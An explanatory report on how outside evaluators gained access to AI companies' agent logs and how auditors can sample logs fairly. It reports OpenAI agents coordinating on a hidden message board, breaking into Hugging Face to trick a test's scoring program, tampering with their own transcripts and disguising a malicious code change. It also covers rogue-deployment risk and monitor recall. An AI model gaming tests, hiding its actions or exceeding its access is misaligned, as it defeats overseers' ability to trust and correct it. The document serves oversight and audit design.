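In August 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 raw transcripts of its agents, and in October Anthropic gave six others nearly the same access as its own staff. Each company chose its investigators and negotiated with them over what they could see and publish. Anthropic's terms exclude customer data, and the researchers at OpenAI worked on records of an internal test. Outside investigators have therefore learned much more about agents in company test environments than about agents in hospitals, banks or travel agencies.

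### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part after finding an unauthorised message board. They had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. METR published their report on 26 August.

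At the start, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to its package server that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers could not check the claim about 26 June under the agreed scope. The dates also excluded some of the agents' activity: they had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

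Within that scope, the researchers could read transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not access it either.

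METR and Redwood were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to the company. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. If the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe an important omission, METR could signal this in a statement at the top of the report. METR wrote there that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, though readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important.

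Reading the transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the agents' reasoning showed that they could already produce the answers. The break-in was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hugging Face's own analysis had counted roughly 17,600 actions by the intruders, but investigators can't easily tell which motive the agents had from a list of actions on a victim's servers.

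Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omitted the agents' prompt. METR's outside report, published the same day, did not print the prompt either, but it disclosed that the instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

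On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI said during the second visit that it had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the software flaws the agents had used.

A set chosen this way depends on what the company already knows about an attack. It would probably include an agent that stole a password, but could easily leave out one that read the message board and decided not to help. An estimate of how many agents joined the attack would probably be too high if it were based on such a set.

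For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It supplied the transcripts of every run of the test by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose text contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. The research model produced 1,074 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, produced the other 122. Together with the first set, which overlapped with the second, this made about 1,300 transcripts. An auditor can check a search for one address far more easily than a list of suspicious signs, because she can see exactly what it will find and miss.

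The researchers corrected at least one basic misunderstanding on that visit. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

The researchers still had to check whether any agents were missing from their set. OpenAI had saved a copy of the message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, which the researchers could compare with the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

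A sample of 100 messages is large enough to reveal a big gap in the evidence. If the researchers had traced all 100, they could have been 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 3% of all messages came from agents outside the set.

The check works because the messages and the transcripts came from different systems. If someone had left out an agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board. An auditor at Ruth's travel agency could similarly draw 100 booking changes from the airline's records and ask the agency for the run behind each.

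However, OpenAI supplied both records, and the check could not detect agents that only read the board or communicated elsewhere. Some agents did pass files to each other through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through OpenAI's package server. METR found that figure plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

The researchers had a transcript from each agent, but most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. METR therefore estimated that it had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, so the actions behind several thousand messages could be missing. Agents had also altered some of the records.

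The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They needed the estimates to put the actions of hundreds of agents in order.

### Investigators who could not read the evidence themselves

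Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. Reading ten hours a day each, the three researchers would have finished three transcripts of that length in six days.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. OpenAI let the researchers use its models for free and, at their request, had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute by the third visit. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model time, and METR took no payment.

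The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could, but a passage from a transcript often made little sense without a great deal of context. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while:

- While preparing a chart, one analyst left out a large amount of data.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for altered records missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had founded the message board.

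The results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded a question. They estimated that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates were around 50% because they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

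GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but using one could have meant sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that by running an openly available model on its own machines.

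METR concedes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the researchers had only six days and could not have covered this much material without AI. The findings they could check against a quoted passage or a second record are more reliable than those that rely on an analyst's summary of a transcript nobody read in full.

Random samples helped with part of this problem. To estimate how far one coordinating agent's influence had spread, the researchers drew 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with that agent. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Even this rough estimate would not have been possible from striking examples chosen by an AI analyst.

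### What METR had asked for

In July, METR published a list of what independent investigators need after a serious incident. It reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the researchers received.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
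| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data, for instance to count similar incidents | Nothing, because causes in training were out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

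The researchers' access to transcripts and interviews came closest to what METR wanted, and it helped them describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave. To explain how the agents had come to behave this way, the researchers would have needed access to the main model and its training data.

METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, as well as the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. More transcripts of the same kind could have helped to answer that last question.

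METR acknowledged in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was narrower. It answered its seven questions and took about four weeks from the agreement to publication.

### How independent was the investigation?

Critics objected that OpenAI had given too few people access to too little information. They mainly complained that the company under investigation had set the dates and limited the questions, and that it could redact the report. It could also refuse to invite METR next time. They thought OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without giving up much control.

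The limits on dates and questions are harder to justify than the other restrictions. OpenAI had already told a security conference about the message boards in May and the later break-ins at its own systems, so excluding these events no longer kept them secret. The other criticisms are weaker. OpenAI widened the evidence after the researchers pointed out gaps, which a company intent on hiding something would have had little reason to do. It could also reasonably lock away the model that had led an attack like this.

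METR defended its approach in a footnote, saying that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. The researchers admitted that these concerns influenced their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and said the exercise had set "an excellent precedent".

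This defence is candid, and METR's concern was realistic. OpenAI had no duty to give anyone access, so it might have refused later investigators if this investigation had been too unpleasant. But the same concern gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't tell where it did so. They have good grounds to trust its answers to the seven questions, since it had raw transcripts and tested their completeness, but the researchers were not allowed to look elsewhere, so readers can't conclude that there was nothing else to find.

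### Access to models instead of logs

METR had accepted similar compromises earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop.

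Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.

Researchers often call the first kind of access "sampling access", which is easy to confuse with access to a random sample of logs. Sampling from a model means sending it prompts and collecting the answers. An evaluator with this access can create as many new transcripts as she likes but can't open any records of what the company's agents have already done.

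METR relied largely on published documents and the companies' own accounts to learn what had already happened inside them. According to The Decoder, METR's report described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The rate of such incidents can't be calculated without knowing how many runs were searched, and a company that monitored its agents carefully and reported honestly might disclose more incidents than one that did neither.

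The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until they approved the use of their non-public information, they could leave the project without any announcement. A company that disliked how its assessment was going could therefore have dropped out without readers ever knowing it had taken part. Even if none did, readers can't be sure that the report includes the companies with the worst evidence.

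Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It set a fairly high bar for objecting and tried not to encourage comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

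METR made most of these points itself, and wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The August investigation was narrower, covering one company and a few days, but its researchers could check the company's account against the original records.

### METR at Anthropic

On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators, The Straits Times reported.

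These terms address two of the main complaints about those OpenAI set. METR can use transcripts from other periods to look for a pattern, and people can read much more for themselves in eight weeks than in six days. METR still depends on Anthropic to find the records, although preparing transcripts for METR had already led the company to find its fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

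Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October Reuters reported that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters story carried by CNA, quotes a source who said that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

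On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

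The six independent evaluators at Anthropic still can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may share those details after an internal review if the stakes are high enough. For similar reasons, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators are doing.

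METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has set up three tiers, and the other evaluators have less:

| Tier | What evaluators see | Do they need approval to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First, for example SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes |
| Second | More information | No, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, only METR | Nearly the access of an employee | No, but Anthropic can require redactions |

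Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of outside review can differ within a few weeks. For the earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report. They had started before Anthropic announced the new system, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. It neither did so nor made any redactions. But the public can read only the reviews that a company has not vetoed, so a published review is weak evidence that a veto does no harm.

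For the later one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on another point, saying the models might already have passed the point at which the company's own early warning should apply.

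Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from that review, which went beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Nearly employee-level access also gives six people more to read than they can manage. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that a team this small would use most of its time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which officials work permanently inside large banks. Krell replied that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice. His firm works in security, so he has some stake in more auditing, but the August investigation supports his point because its three people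 could cover 1,300 transcripts only by relying on unreliable AI analysts.

### OpenAI's assessors and the logs that remain closed

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to fulfil a voluntary White House accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The accord provides for an external auditor, whose value depends on which records she can open. Each company's agreement with her will largely determine that access.

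OpenAI's new agreements with four outside organisations do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include training and evaluation data, source code and monitoring systems. The agreements are still welcome, thezvi writes, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the four organisations are credible.

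Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to anything employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule makes access to logs more valuable, because an assessor who hears about an incident from an engineer could use the transcript to establish what happened without the company's confirmation.

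Apollo will test, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have avoided trying to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems, "flagged behaviors", models, test results and relevant training data. To measure what share of such attempts the monitoring systems catch, Apollo would also need unflagged runs, which OpenAI's list does not specifically include. Apollo might find some through the monitoring systems, but the published terms do not guarantee a random sample.

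METR has proposed its own standards for such agreements. On 14 October it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. If companies disclosed these, readers could at least tell which logs an evaluator had not seen.

The largest publicly known gap in outside access at Anthropic is that METR's six employees can't see customer data. They can examine how the company tests its models and how its safeguards work, but they can't open a run like Ruth's. If a Claude agent at a travel agency moved the wrong passenger, they would have to learn about it from the agency, Daniel or an Anthropic employee who was allowed to see the run.

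## How can an auditor draw a fair sample while access stays restricted?

An auditor can read a random sample of logs without getting free access to the rest. The company first commits to a complete list of records, so that it can't change them unnoticed. The auditor then reads records picked at random, and she sees full text or names only when she has a reason. An approver checks her sampling plan once instead of judging every record she opens.

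### Fixing the list before the draw

A company can start with append-only storage, which lets software add records but not edit or delete them. This keeps most careless or dishonest staff from altering the logs. But whoever administers the storage may be able to turn the protection off, so the auditor needs her own way to detect changes.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

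Suppose the travel agency's list contains only four records, and Ruth's run is the third. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers one record and the previous fingerprint:

- L1 = hash of record 1
- L2 = hash of L1 and record 2
- L3 = hash of L2 and record 3
- L4 = hash of L3 and record 4

If the agency later edits Ruth's run to show one passenger, L3 and L4 both change. An auditor who already holds the old L4 will notice. If nobody outside the agency holds it, the agency can recalculate both fingerprints and present a chain that looks intact, so Zhao recommends that another party hold a checkpoint such as L4.

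A simple chain like this is awkward for sampling. To check Ruth's run against L4, the auditor also needs the text of record 4, which she may have no reason to read. A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs:

- F1, F2, F3 and F4 = hashes of the four records
- F12 = hash of F1 and F2
- F34 = hash of F3 and F4
- root = hash of F12 and F34

To prove that Ruth's run is on the list, the agency gives the auditor the run and two fingerprints, F4 and F12. The auditor calculates F3 from the run, combines it with F4 to get F34, combines that with F12, and compares the result with the root she already holds. She does not see the texts of the other three records. For a list of a million records, the proof takes only 20 fingerprints.

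Hashing alone does not reliably hide a short record. Someone who suspects that record 4 reads "seat 12A, no fee" could hash that phrase and see whether the result matches F4. The agency can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to each record before hashing it.

The audit then runs in this order:

1. The agency closes the list and sends the auditor the root and the number of records. It can no longer replace a record without changing the root.
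2. The auditor draws random numbers. If she takes them from a public source that both sides named in advance, such as the next national lottery draw, the agency can also check that she didn't pick a celebrity's session.
3. Software that both sides have agreed on converts the numbers into positions on the list.
4. The agency opens the records at those positions and supplies the proofs.

If the agency knew which positions would be drawn before it closed the list, it could put harmless records there. In a stratified sample, it also has to fix each record's group before the draw. Otherwise it could move a risky session into a group from which the auditor draws few records. The auditor can check the groups as she reads, and if a session from the low-risk group contains a bank transfer, the wrong grouping is itself a finding.

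The agency should send a new root often. If it sends one every quarter, it has up to three months to remove an embarrassing record without anyone outside being able to tell. Sending one daily reduces that to at most a day.

The tree can still be checked after a lawful deletion. If Ruth had her run erased, the agency could delete the text and keep F3, so the other records would still match the root. The auditor would see that a record was missing and could ask for evidence of the erasure request. Without that evidence, the agency could claim that any missing record had been deleted at a customer's request.

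### What the fingerprints can't prove

All of this shows only that the agency hasn't changed the list since it sent the root. The agency's software could still have left things out or written false records, and an agent's false statement gets a valid fingerprint like any other record.

In Zhao's example of the emailing agent, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. It records three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

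Zhao also proves more generally that no test of an agent's own log can detect a forbidden action the agent never logged, however good the log's signatures are, because the log would be identical if the agent had not taken the action. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that system caught all 28.

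The auditor therefore needs a second record that neither the agent nor its operators write, such as the airline's bookings. The auditor should check each record against the other to find any booking changes that the agency never logged and any logged changes that never happened. Zhao adds that the second record should hold only the fields the test requires, so that it doesn't become another store of private text.

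A reliable record of one unapproved payment can be enough to disprove a claim such as "a person approves every payment". To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no payment is missing from the records. Fingerprints mainly help preserve what was logged, which is easier than showing that every payment was logged.

### Opening records in stages

Random selection determines which records the auditor opens, but not how much of each she needs to see. She can start with masked text and ask for more only when that isn't enough. The table shows one possible set of rules, with Ruth's run as the example.

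| Stage | When it opens | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Masked text | The draw selects the record | PERSON 1 asked for a change, and the seats of PERSON 1 and PERSON 2 both moved |
| Raw text | She writes down what she needs and why | The airline's confirmation, to check whether the booking covered both people |
| Identity | She gives a reason and a second person, from outside the audit team, approves | The names of Ruth and Daniel |

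She would rarely need the third stage. If Daniel should be told about the mistake, the agency can write to him without telling her who he is. If she suspects that ten sessions belong to one user, she can check whether they share a label such as USER 7.

The second stage needs a rule about refusals, because an approver who can quietly decline requests can again decide what evidence the auditor sees. The agency might object that a request goes beyond the audit's purpose, and sometimes it will be right. But if it refuses and the auditor can't settle the question any other way, she should count the session as a failure and report the refusal.

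If the fingerprints cover only the raw text, an auditor who holds the masked version can't check it against the root. To prevent this, the agency can mask every record before the draw and include fingerprints of both the raw and masked versions in the tree. When the auditor later opens a raw text, she can see whether the masking hid anything important.

For the same reason, she should also open a few raw texts at random, without needing a suspicion. If the filter replaces both passengers with the same label, for example, the masked transcript looks harmless, so she has no reason to request the raw text. Suppose she reads 3,000 masked sessions and opens the raw text of 50 chosen at random. If those 50 reveal no hidden faults, she can be 95% confident that masking conceals a fault in fewer than about 6% of the sessions. That limit is loose, but tightening it would require opening more raw texts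 and so intrude on more people's privacy.

### An audit of one million sessions

Suppose a company's agents ran a million sessions last quarter. A monitoring model flagged 1,000 of them. Another 49,000 used high-consequence tools, which can move money, delete records or send messages outside the company. The remaining 950,000 were in neither group. The auditor reads 3,000 sessions, or 0.3% of the total, and finds faults only among the flagged ones.

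| Group | Sessions | Read | Chance of selection | Faulty sessions found | Faulty sessions in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 2 | 150 | About 300 |
| High-consequence tools, not flagged | 49,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 33 | 0 | Up to 98 |
| All others | 950,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 950 | 0 | Up to 2,850 |

The two upper limits come from the rule of three: 3/1,500 of 49,000 is 98, and 3/1,000 of 950,000 is 2,850. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, but the auditor can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

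If she had drawn the 3,000 sessions from the whole list without grouping them first, she would have expected to read about three flagged sessions, 147 with high-consequence tools and 2,850 others. If she had then found no faults in either unflagged group, the limit for each would have been about 1,000. Reading more of the sessions with high-consequence tools lowers the limit for that group from 1,000 to 98, but raises it for the other unflagged sessions, which can do less damage.

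The audit is still weak evidence about the monitor. The monitor flagged about 300 faulty sessions and could have missed nearly 2,950, so its recall could be as low as 9%. If the readers notice only 80% of the faults in the sessions they read, the two limits rise to about 120 and 3,560.

For agents that might wipe a hospital's records, a limit of 98 is much too high, so the company would also have to search every log for signs of deletion.

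Reading the 3,000 sampled transcripts at an hour each would take one person more than a year and a half. The loss of privacy is also uneven. A user whose session the monitor flagged has a 50% chance that an auditor will read it, compared with about 0.1% for someone who asked an ordinary question. In return, 997,000 sessions stay closed to the auditor, who sees most of the sampled ones only in masked form.

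### A similar system at the FBI

No AI company has published results from an audit like this. The closest large example that combines access rules with later checks comes from American intelligence work.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies also store Americans' messages. FBI staff may search the stored communications for a name or phone number only if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that they will find it, and keep the search narrow. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, later check searches against this standard.

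For years many searches failed it. In one case, FBI staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 the FBI made several changes:

- Its systems stopped including Section 702 data in every search by default.
- A lawyer had to approve large batches of searches in advance.
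- Staff had to explain in their own words why they were searching for an American.
- Searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups needed special approval.

The Inspector General's report gives these error rates.

| Period | Who checked | What they checked | Share that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI auditors | A sample of 2,159 searches | 18% |
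| 2021 | Justice Department lawyers | The searches they reviewed | 9.4% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI auditors | A sample of 558 searches | 4% |
| 2022 | Justice Department lawyers | The searches they reviewed | 3.1% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department lawyers | All 9,089 searches labelled as being about Americans | 0.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, partly because the FBI's samples also included searches of other surveillance data, but both sets of reviewers found a steep fall. By the last period, 37 of the 68 failures were typing errors. Counting breaches of other rules, such as missing approvals, 127 of the 9,089 searches were faulty, or 1.4%.

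The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* attributes that rate to measures taken since 2021. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agrees that the measures helped but can't say how much each contributed, because several took effect at nearly the same time. The Office also relied on the department's own lawyers to decide which searches broke the rules.

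A 2024 law required the department to check every search that the FBI had labelled as being about an American. The department's lawyers also drew a random sample of 498 searches with the opposite label and found four faulty ones. Two of the four were about Americans and had escaped the required approval because they were mislabelled. Checking only the searches labelled as being about Americans would have missed them, just as an auditor who reads only flagged sessions can't find what the monitor missed.

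From 2019, the FBI's search system hid the results of a search about an American until the employee gave a reason. At first, staff could pick a reason from a menu, and the surveillance court doubted that this forced anyone to think. Some staff then found ways to read the results without giving a reason, so since September 2023 all staff have had to write one before the search runs. An AI company could require auditors to write their reason from the start, before any raw text opens.

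### Searches that never reached the list

The most serious criticism is that some searches went uncounted. In August 2024, the department's lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main system that let staff pick out a particular person's messages from a set of results. The FBI hadn't treated this as a search, so the system kept no record of reasons, approvals or past use. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records.

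Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025, and the share that followed the rules, are therefore unknown. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for stricter limits, calls the episode a systemic violation of the 2024 law. The department's lawyers believe that most of the uncounted searches would have met the standard, since each only narrowed a search that someone had already run. Without records, neither the lawyers nor their critics can prove whether that is true.

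Later official figures have the same limitation. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, but only for searches that the FBI had identified as being about Americans and the department had reviewed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports a similar 98.5% from the federal privacy board and presents it as a strong argument for renewing the law. Both figures could be accurate and still not cover a tool that left no records.

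The lawyers who found the filter had no direct access to the system, but they sometimes watched FBI staff use it during visits and training, and had found other problems that way. An auditor of AI agents should also watch engineers work with the logs, because searches made with a tool that doesn't write to the access log won't appear in any sample drawn from it.

Just Security favors having a judge approve searches about Americans in advance over relying on the government's internal checks. That would suit an investigator who already has a name to search for, but it wouldn't help an auditor find faults that nobody suspects. Someone outside the company could still approve the auditor's plan and handle disputes over raw text. Outsiders who want to see the FBI's errors have had to sue. Eddington (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered the Justice Department to give the Cato Institute, a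 think tank, records of rule violations. In June the Cato Institute (2026) was still in court over incidents from 2023 and 2024.

The controls may also have discouraged useful searches. The FBI's searches about Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. Most of the earlier total came from one investigation of foreign hackers, and the change to the default explains much of the later decline. But several officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues were avoiding searches because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline. None of the staff who ran searches said they did this themselves, and nobody has studied the reasons properly.

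AI companies could see the same effect if engineers expect trouble for opening a log on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Random samples partly make up for this, because no employee has to state a suspicion under her own name before someone reads a log.

### Draft standards for agent records

Agent logs will be easier to sample if companies record the same things. Zhao compares several drafts from 2025 and 2026 and finds that they leave out details an auditor needs. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident audit records. But its minimum fields include only the action the agent requested, not details such as an email's recipient. A December 2025 guide from OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends recording those details. In Ruth's case, an entry such as "change booking", with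 no passengers named, could meet the Task Force draft's minimum.

Zhao mainly proposes that each deployment should name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's. This would help auditors more than stronger signatures would, because it can reveal missing entries.

Tallam proposes that the system controlling an agent write a structured record of every decision to allow, change or stop an action. Investigators could then work out bounds on what the agent did even if some records were lost. Tallam could reconstruct the records every time in tests of the core software, but hasn't yet tested the full design with live agents.

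These designs are well ahead of practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's action to the person who authorised it, confirm that the action stayed within that authority, and contest it afterwards.

### Missing texts and divided records

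Under zero data retention, the model developer has no text to put on the list. If their contract allowed it, the developer could still keep a fingerprint of each session and leave the text with the customer. An auditor could then count the sessions and check that a transcript from the customer matched what the model had processed. But she couldn't reconstruct a transcript that the customer had deleted.

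Even when every company keeps its records, the records of a single run may be split among several companies. Ruth's, for instance, are divided between the model developer, the agency and the airline. Each company could commit to its own list, but the auditor can match the entries only if they share an identifier. She also needs permission from all three companies.

If each company still has its part of 90% of the sessions, and the losses are unrelated, all three parts survive for only 73%. Of the 1,500 high-consequence sessions in the example, about 400 would be incomplete. She could still judge some of those from the surviving parts. If she left out the rest when calculating her limit, she would be assuming that the missing records were no worse than the others. A company with something to hide could exploit that assumption.
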